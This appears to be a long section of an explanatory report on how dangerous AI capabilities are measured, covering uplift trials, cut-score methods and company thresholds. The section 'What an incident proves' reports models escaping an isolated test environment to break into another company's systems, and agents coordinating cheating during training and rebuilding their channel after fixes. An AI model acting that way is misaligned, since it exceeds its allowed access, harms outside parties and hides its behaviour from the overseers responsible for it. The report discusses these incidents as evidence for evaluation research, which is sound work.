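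Researchers have fitted such curves to ordinary benchmarks, with mixed success. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses one to translate loss into MMLU scores, but the curve can't predict a score above 80%, however good the model is. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares ways of predicting scores from loss. Predictions from average loss over all tokens had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 15 points on MMLU and 27 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Giving more weight to the tokens most relevant to each task reduced these errors to about 4 and 8 points.

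An error of 15 points would make the curve useless for deciding whether a model has reached expert level. Weighting the tokens helps a lot, but the evaluator then needs test scores to learn the weights, which removes much of the simplicity that made loss attractive. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the plain average was slightly better than the weighted one.

Even a curve that fits every existing model may fail on the next one, for example because a new developer uses different training data or a different tokenizer. If the new model reasons for an hour before answering, its test score could rise by 20 points at the same loss, and the curve would underestimate it. The curve would overestimate a model that trained on a lot of security writing and learned the usual phrases and layout faster than the skill. Underestimating is worse for safety, because it can make a dangerous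 model look safe.

An evaluator can check for such errors by also giving the test to some of the new models. If their scores fall close to the curve, loss may be good enough for comparing the many intermediate versions a developer produces during training, most of which nobody would pay to test in full. A finished model trained with new methods would still need the test, since those methods are the most likely reason for the old curve to be wrong.

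## Trials and real use: whether high scores carry over

In the summer of 2025, a research organisation called Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, novices with access to OpenAI's o3 and other leading models completed the main set of tasks about as rarely as novices who had only the internet, even though o3 had outscored 94% of specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

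Researchers call this kind of experiment an uplift trial. It compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, to measure what the model adds to their work. The word "uplift" implies an improvement, though a trial may find none. Companies also don't all use the word the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, rather than for a change in what people can do.

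### How an uplift trial works

As in the persuasion experiments, the researchers assign people to the groups at random. A comparison without random assignment can mislead. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid, in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But nobody assigned the teams to use AI or not. Anyone who can connect an AI agent to a contest platform probably knows more about computers than the average entrant, and might have solved a challenge without AI.

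The control group usually has ordinary internet access, because anyone who might misuse a model has that already. Keeping AI out of this group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI features, and that people can go home and ask a chatbot. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of a model, a true effect of $\Delta$ will on average look like

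$$(1-c)\Delta.$$

A gain of 20 points will therefore look like 15 if a quarter of the control group cheats.

Before the trial starts, the researchers register the outcome they will judge it by. If they could choose afterwards from 20 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level, even if the model had no effect.

They also need enough people. Suppose a share $p_C$ of the control group succeeds, and a share $p_M$ of the people with models. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

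$$n = 8.56 \times \frac{p_C(1-p_C) + p_M(1-p_M)}{(p_M - p_C)^2}$$

people, where 8.56 comes from the chosen error rates. Small differences between low success rates are very expensive to detect.

| Success with the internet only | Success with models | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 72 |
| 12.0% | 27.0% | about 115 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.4% | about 1,600 |

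For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants, or 55 per group if split equally, which is too few for any row of the table. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would nearly double the number of participants needed.

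Researchers can get more precise results from a small sample if each person works both with and without the model. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of repairing vulnerable code, each participant tackles two problems alone and two with a model's help, with 30 minutes for each and web access throughout. Comparing each person's scores with and without the model cancels out much of the difference in skill between people. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, this gives the same precision as splitting four times as many people into two groups. The design suits short tasks, because in a trial that lasts for weeks, people who lost access to the model would keep whatever they had learned from it.

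### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results of Active Site's trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each person worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials.

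All participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no training in the laboratory techniques. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

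The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without them. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

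The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore probably have missed a doubling, which anyone responsible for biosecurity would want to know about.

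After seeing how few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the analysis's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% chance that the models help at all. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have given, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the result makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using these models.

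The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

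People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 task steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that is ahead at one step will tend to be ahead at the next. The records are still useful because they show where people got stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description of this kind instead of statistical power. That seems right for finding out how models help. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards also has to know how much the model helps, which a few well-described cases can't show.

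Several of the trial's findings suggest why the high test scores didn't carry over. The virology test gives the model questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. For the DNA task, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and people with access to a model requested the right materials no more often than people without one.

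Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching someone do them. Of the people with access to models, 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so simply encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

The models date from mid-2025 and changed during the trial. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Novices may also get better at using models. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI now and how well they would do with the same model after a few years of practice. The trial shows only how well people did in 2025. It also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find, and it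 covered only one route to producing a virus, so finding no benefit there would not rule out a benefit on another route.

### From written answers to physical work

Models helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

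On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, so the extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. Most earned an hourly wage with no reward for right answers. This removed a motive for cheating but gave them little reason to persist with a difficult question when they worked without AI. Even so, these problems don't easily explain such a large effect.

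A three-and-a-half-fold improvement is above the laboratory trial's entire interval. The most likely reason is that a novice can pass a written test by copying a good answer from a model, but has to do the laboratory work to grow healthy cells. The study therefore shows that people can get knowledge out of the models, but not what they could do with it. The first finding isn't trivial, since 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

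One study tested written plans, a step between answering questions and doing laboratory work. CSIS reports that nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had written a feasible plan, 54% of the group with a model would have. However, someone who writes a feasible plan may still fail to carry it out.

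### A security trial and its sequel

Computer security requires no manual skill, so a model's score might carry over more easily. AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to test this. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges. Half the participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

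AI's effects on whether people completed a whole attack were mostly too small or uncertain to be statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience.

A gain of 18 percentage points can arise by chance when the groups are small. If there were 40 novices in each group and their completion rates were 30% and 48%, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled weaker participants to finish, the two sets of finishers would differ in skill.

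AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it helped people get started and gave them a reason to continue. The models' safeguards hindered some people, since the models refused at least one request from half of those with AI.

By April 2026, these results were a poor guide to the danger. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions to the agent and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

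Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible, but they did not give it to novices, so this was not another uplift trial. In one case, a model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, so not every success was independent. The targets were also passive, with nobody trying to stop the attack.

Still, the agent's success shows how quickly a trial can go out of date. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but a trial needs new participants, and by the time the results are out, people may be using different models in different ways. The change from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that does the work may have mattered as much as the newer model, but Sperisen and colleagues changed both at once, so we can't separate their effects.

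### What an incident proves

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that other frontier models have since turned out to have escaped security evaluations too.

Incidents like these avoid a weakness of most security tests because they involve real systems, with no flaw planted for a model to find. Each incident proves that a model can carry out such an attack at least once, under the conditions of that incident. This is enough to disprove any claim, based on low benchmark scores, that the attack was impossible.

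A single incident doesn't show how often a model succeeds. One break-in could be the only success in ten opportunities or in 100,000, and we would estimate the model's reliability very differently in each case. A series of monitored failures can be more informative. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%.

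Some evidence suggests that the OpenAI incident was not a fluke. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating some weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt their communication channel.

The incident doesn't include a human comparison either, so we can't call the attack superhuman. Because several agents cooperated, a fair comparison would need a team of human specialists with the same starting point, the same amount of time and permission to attack the same systems. The incident also doesn't show how the balance between attack and defence has changed, because the defenders used AI too. After the break-in, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

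Real use can give a success rate if someone counts the failures. In a 2026 study that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the designs and found that 16 worked, about 5%. To judge how much the models helped, we would still need to know how many of the same researchers' designs would have worked without them. The researchers were also experts with specially adapted models and a well-equipped laboratory, so we can infer very little from their 5% about what a novice could do.

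### Whether to measure the model or the team

In most of this evidence, the result depended on a person and a model working together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that evaluators should focus mainly on such teams instead of asking whether an AI system can beat a person. One of their reasons is that developers build what benchmarks reward, so testing AI against people encourages systems that replace workers and neglects skills such as asking good questions or admitting doubt. This argument is about which systems developers should build, so accepting it need not change how we read a score.

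Their other reason bears directly on scores. They say that tests for misuse, such as help with designing a bioweapon, essentially test a human–AI team, and they think testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. They also cite research that found that making a model as accurate as possible can lower a team's performance, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

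Active Site's trial supports the case for testing teams, since o3's score gave a poor idea of what novices would achieve with it. But there the score overstated the danger. Whether testing the AI alone gives too high or too low an estimate depends on what the person contributes. Let $H$, $A$ and $T$ be the scores of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. An uplift trial measures $T - H$. To find out whether the team does better than either could separately, we need

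$$T - \max(H, A).$$

Zhang and colleagues tested models alone and novices using models. The novices had access to several models, so the table gives the best model's score where possible.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Team's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | −23.9 |
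| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | −18.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 |

On the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, novices working with models would have scored far higher by submitting the best model's answers unchanged. Some may have relied on a weaker model or rejected a correct answer. Their lead on Humanity's Last Exam is less certain because a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online. Testing only novices working with models would have understated what the best model could do on at least two of the four tests.

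This problem is worse for agents that work without a human partner, so they need a separate measure. People using chatbots mostly failed at RAND's harder attacks, but a few months later an agent completed them with almost no help. According to OpenAI, the models carried out the Hugging Face break-in themselves, so a test of how well they assist people would have missed that ability.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone answer a separate question. They would use these tests for quick, cheap screening, simulated people during development, and real participants close to release. They compare AI systems to self-driving cars, which need strict tests of their own even though they share the road with human drivers.

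The remaining disagreement is mostly about which result should count when the two differ. For laboratory work, which somebody has to do by hand, the team's result should count. For an attack carried out entirely on computers, an evaluator should test both and take the higher score, because an attacker can choose whichever works better.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first experiment on real software problems with four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working together in real time, and people and AI taking turns. If RAND had included an agent working alone in its original trial, it could have tested directly whether people using the models achieved less than the models could alone.

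## Expert judgement: turning scores into capability thresholds

A developer that wants to release a model next month can't wait for an uplift trial, so it usually has to judge from test scores whether the model has reached a capability threshold. For that it needs a cut score, which medical schools have long experience of setting. Their pass marks have to represent a standard instead of a rank among candidates, so they usually ask a panel of judges how a barely qualified person would do on the exam.

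### How examiners set a pass mark

The most widely used procedure is the Angoff method, which Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, describe. Each judge estimates, for every question, what share of minimally competent candidates would answer it correctly. The examiners add up each judge's estimates and average the totals. If judge $j$ gives question $i$ the estimate $p_{ij}$, and there are $J$ judges and $I$ questions, then

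$$\text{cut score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{I} p_{ij}.$$

If the judges' average estimates for a five-question test are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the cut score is their sum, 3 out of 5, or 60%. The calculation doesn't use any candidate's result.

A barely qualified person won't always reach the cut score. If the estimates are right and the answers are independent, such a person would get two or fewer of the five questions right about 31% of the time. On 100 questions with the same mix of difficulty, their score would average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Even a perfectly chosen cut score therefore misclassifies many people whose ability is close to it.

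In the bookmark method, examiners first arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, using earlier candidates' results. Each judge reads through them and places a bookmark where a barely qualified person's chance of a right answer falls below an agreed level, commonly two thirds. A statistical model converts the position of the bookmark into a score. In a simple version, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

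$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

Suppose five questions have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the judges place the bookmark after the third. A person with a two-thirds chance of answering that question correctly has an ability of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and would average 62% on the whole test, which becomes the cut score. If the agreed chance were one half instead, judges would in theory move the bookmark further along to compensate, but if they left it in place, the cut score would fall to 50%.

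The bookmark method works poorly for AI tests that have no human baseline, because the examiners need people's results to order the questions by difficulty. They could use models' results instead, but questions that are hard for models may be easy for people.

A third procedure, the Delphi method, doesn't require experts to rate individual questions. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds. A developer could use it to ask directly what score would be worrying. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds that scores of 45–65% are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. These thresholds don't apply to any real test. Asking about the whole test is quicker than asking about every question, but experts can then name a figure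 without having thought about what answering the questions requires.

### How much judges disagree

Nobody can check a cut score against a known correct value. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* acknowledges that there is no "gold standard" and that the result depends on both the method and the panel. In *Standard setting*, the pass rate varied considerably between a modified Angoff method and one that ranks candidates against each other. Shulruf and colleagues cite a case in which three panels judging the same questions arrived at different cut scores, even when they used the same method.

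One cause is that judges may imagine very different people when they picture someone who is barely qualified. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* adds that specialists may not know what candidates at that level have learned, and that novice judges' estimates tend to drift towards the average. A single judge can also be inconsistent, for example by rating a barely qualified person as more likely to answer a harder question correctly than an easier one. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) measured this inconsistency using the results of 358 final-year medical students.

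Recommendations for the size of an Angoff panel range from 5 to 30 judges. One earlier study, which Shulruf and colleagues discuss, found that it would take at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95% sure of a cut score within one question of the right one. If that figure comes from the usual formula for a margin of error, the judges' own cut scores had a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{87}}{1.96} \approx 4.8 \text{ questions}.$$

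The margin of error would be about 2.4 questions for a panel of 15 such judges and 3.3 for a panel of eight.

Shulruf and colleagues simulated 4,900 panels, so they could set the true cut score in advance and see how close each panel came. They found little benefit in using more than 15 to 20 judges, except on very short tests. Panels that mixed experts and non-experts were more precise than panels of only one group, because the simulation assumed, based on earlier research, that experts are stricter. A second round, in which judges saw each other's estimates but no test results, made almost no difference.

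Agreement among the judges was also a poor sign that they were right, explaining only about 5% of the variation in how close panels came to the true cut score. A panel of equally strict judges can agree closely on a figure that is much too high. The simulation assumed that strict and lenient judges balance out over many panels. If most AI experts share a mistaken view of how hard an attack is, adding judges will make the panel's estimate more precise without correcting the error.

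There is some direct evidence on how well experts agree about AI. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current systems could automate various work tasks, with at least two experts for each task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539. The measure is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so these experts disagreed 46% as much as people rating at random. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.67 even for exploratory evaluations of AI capabilities. It also rejects the common habit of calling a middling value "moderate" agreement and moving on, because the scale behind that label comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. The experts had experience of building or studying AI systems and were rating what exists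 now. Predicting which score would make a model dangerous is presumably harder.

### Giving a model a human pass mark

Published studies that apply pass marks to AI models tend to borrow marks already set for people. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) gives language models questions from professional certification exams and compares their accuracy with the 70% pass mark that some of these exams use. It treats a model that reaches 70% as comparable to a "minimally qualified human candidate".

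This is a reasonable description of the model's exam result, but it is weaker evidence of competence than it would be for a person. An exam tests only part of what a job requires, and examiners assume that a candidate's other skills roughly match the ones tested. A person who can recall the rules on site safety has usually also spent time on sites, but a model may know every rule and be unable to read a drawing. A hypothetical model that scored 95% on recall questions and 45% on judgement questions would average 70% and pass, but a sensible employer would not regard it as a barely qualified manager.

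A pass mark also applies only to a particular set of questions. Another organisation whose exams appear in the same study adjusts its pass mark between versions to allow for differences in difficulty. A benchmark threshold may also need to change if the benchmark's owner removes faulty questions or adds harder ones.

Judges could adapt the Angoff method to a security test by imagining the least capable system that could carry out a specified attack, then estimating its chance of success on each task. They would lack the experience of doctors on a medical panel, who have met many barely qualified doctors, because the system they have to imagine has an uneven mix of abilities and may not exist yet.

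*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests starting from the harm instead. It notes that a threshold for finding vulnerabilities could be a test score, a number of flaws found from a given list, or a described level such as that of a high-school student. Experts should be able to agree from the results whether the model has passed it. One example is a model that can spread through a network with a high probability of evading standard security software. Evaluators could test this against the products that critical infrastructure in a given country has to use. The threshold then depends on the defences in use, so nobody needs to imagine a borderline attacker. However, evaluators have to update it whenever those defences change.

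### Reporting a score without a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer without a human baseline to explain why it has none and to offer another reference point. For full credit, the developer has to support its reason, for example with a rough estimate of what the baseline would have cost.

If the reference point comes from experts, the developer has to describe how it consulted them. For full credit, it must also explain why the comparison is valid and what the main uncertainties are. A developer whose model is well behind the best can instead show that a more capable model scored higher. This works only if somebody has established that the stronger model is safe enough, because otherwise the comparison shows only that a more dangerous model exists.

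Two further rules apply whether or not people took the test. The developer should state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those ranges before or after running the test. It should also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. For full credit, it should say whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside body. It may change its interpretation later if it learns something new, as long as it acknowledges the change.

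*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 framework for judging claims about artificial general intelligence, uses a similar standard. It gives its top rating to thresholds that are fixed in advance and whose later revisions apply only to future results, and its lowest to thresholds that can be changed retrospectively. Without such a rule, a company that expected its model to score 50% and set the limit at 60% could respond to a score of 65% by raising the limit to 70% and applying the new limit to that result.

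*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of a registered rule. The company would move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of these five conditions held:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points in an uplift trial;
- testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts;
- internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios;
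- more than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

Requiring three conditions protects against a single faulty test. If a harmless model had a 20% chance of meeting each condition by mistake, independently, it would meet three or more only about 6% of the time. But the rule could clear a model that beat experts on every benchmark and doubled novices' success from 40% to 80%, provided it met none of the other conditions. Registering a rule prevents a company from moving the limit but doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one.

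### How comparisons with the last model let the limit creep up

The easiest substitute for a human baseline is the previous model's score, but many small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls this "ratcheting".

Suppose a company accepts a new model if it scores no more than five points above the last one on a test of hazardous knowledge. The first model scores 20%, and each of the next eight scores five points more than the one before. All eight pass, and the last scores 60%. If experts had agreed at the start that 50% was worrying, the seventh model would have reached that threshold and still been accepted.

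A sensible argument for comparing models with each other is that releasing a model may add little danger if an equally capable one is already freely available, since anyone who wants to misuse it can use the existing one. Reflection AI uses this kind of argument when it rates its open model Beam as making no material difference. The argument is weaker when the new model is slightly better than the old one, and it can't justify the first release in the series.

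A company can avoid most of this problem by comparing every new model with the same older model, ideally one whose effects researchers have studied in a trial. The eighth model in the example would then be 40 points above the reference point, which is too large a gain to describe as a small step.

### Why failing an easy test means more than passing it

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are easier than causing the harm they are meant to warn about. Someone who can't answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through that work, but many people who can answer them couldn't either. These tests can therefore rule an ability out but can't confirm it. In another of the invented examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a company takes a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill. It treats a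 higher score as only minor evidence of that skill and runs more tests.

We can see the difference with Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 30% chance beforehand that a model has a dangerous ability. An easy test would be passed by 98% of models that have it and 60% of models that don't. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.98}{0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 41\%,$$

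and after a fail it is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.02}{0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 2\%.$$

On a hard test, by contrast, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. If 30% of models with the ability pass, and 1% of those without it, a pass raises the chance that a model has the ability from 30% to 93%, while a fail lowers it only to 23%.

A fail on an easy test is less reassuring when elicitation is poor. If poor prompts, missing tools or refusals cause 30% of the dangerous models to fail, a failing model has a 24% chance of being dangerous instead of 2%, so the developer learns very little from the result.

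### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows one company using several ways to reach a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four written tests to judge this, each with a cut score taken from human experts. It calls these scores "indicative", so a model that reaches one isn't automatically rated High.

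| Test | Source of the cut score | Cut score | Astra | Astra with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 80th percentile of 36 virologists (approximate) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, with open answers | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | the experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
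| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cut score on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treats it as High. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra passes only if refusals are counted as successes. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as successes because the model had refused them or held back part of the answer. Astra would have needed to know ten of those 16 to reach the 80% cut score. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what the model knows, so it is the right figure to use when ruling out an ability, but it is only weak evidence that the model has that ability.

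Three of the four cut scores are scores that about one expert in five would exceed. But the fourth is a group's score, which is usually higher than a typical member's, as it was for the majority votes on SuperGLUE. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, so recruiting one or two different people could move it by several points.

These tests no longer separate new models from old ones very well. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, well above 31%. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because models may be close to the highest possible scores. It also accepts that laboratory trials could change its conclusion. The cut scores here came from human comparisons, but the level depended on a judgement about how to combine conflicting results.

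For the Critical level in biology, the model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process on its own. OpenAI uses four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. No human group had taken these tests to provide a cut score. OpenAI chose cut scores for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that this was difficult. On one test, the predictions would have to explain 60% of the variation in how changes to a human protein affect what it does. Astra's predictions explained 40%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's explained 30%. Astra fell short on all four tests, so OpenAI did not classify it as Critical.

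A flaw in an older test shows how unreliable such a limit can be. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the test was meant to hide this from the model. OpenAI had set the limit at 30% after surveying 20 experts. It later found that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the software. With that information, a model could presumably score about 20% by guessing, two thirds of the way to a limit meant to indicate a dangerous skill. Astra scored zero, and OpenAI has retired the test.

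### Deciding that Astra was Critical in security

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, rather than a cut score, for rating a model Critical in computer security, and either one is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as hardened.

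Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

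The strongest evidence came from much harder tests, in which OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but contributed no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. These successes are like a pass on the hard test in the Bayes example, because a model without the ability would almost never achieve them.

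The security firm Irregular, which OpenAI asked to test Astra separately, found less complete capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because the testers meant different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI let Astra run for so long with up to 64 helper agents.

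One browser and one operating system provide little evidence about "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It based its judgement mainly on demonstrations and used benchmarks as supporting evidence. It did not consider human performance, since no team of specialists attempted the same attacks in the same time. The threshold did not require that comparison, because it describes what a model can do to a target, whether or not people could do it faster.

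OpenAI had also acted before it confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that level, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. In practice, "cannot rule out" was a lower threshold that required weaker evidence and triggered many of the same precautions.

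OpenAI assesses a third category, AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real faults in the company's research experiments but was still below the cut score for High, although 31% was enough in virology.

OpenAI tested o3-mini's persuasiveness in early 2025, but persuasion is not among the three categories it assesses for Astra. The evidence that models can out-persuade champion debaters therefore can't count towards a High or Critical rating. OpenAI could still restrict persuasive uses through other policies, but readers of a persuasion score can't look up what level the company would consider dangerous.

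### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models against two thresholds in seven areas of risk, including persuasion. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model beyond it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a model beyond it should not be developed or released until its makers have reduced the risk. The researchers derive both lines from scenarios that specify who might misuse a model, in what setting, and with which abilities.

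None of the models crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for attacks on computer systems, while most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The two yellow lines mark different standards, so this doesn't mean that the models were better at persuading than at hacking. A model succeeds in the persuasion tests if it significantly shifts the opinions of people or of other models. An ordinary canvasser might do that too, so a model can enter the yellow zone for persuasion without being better than a person.

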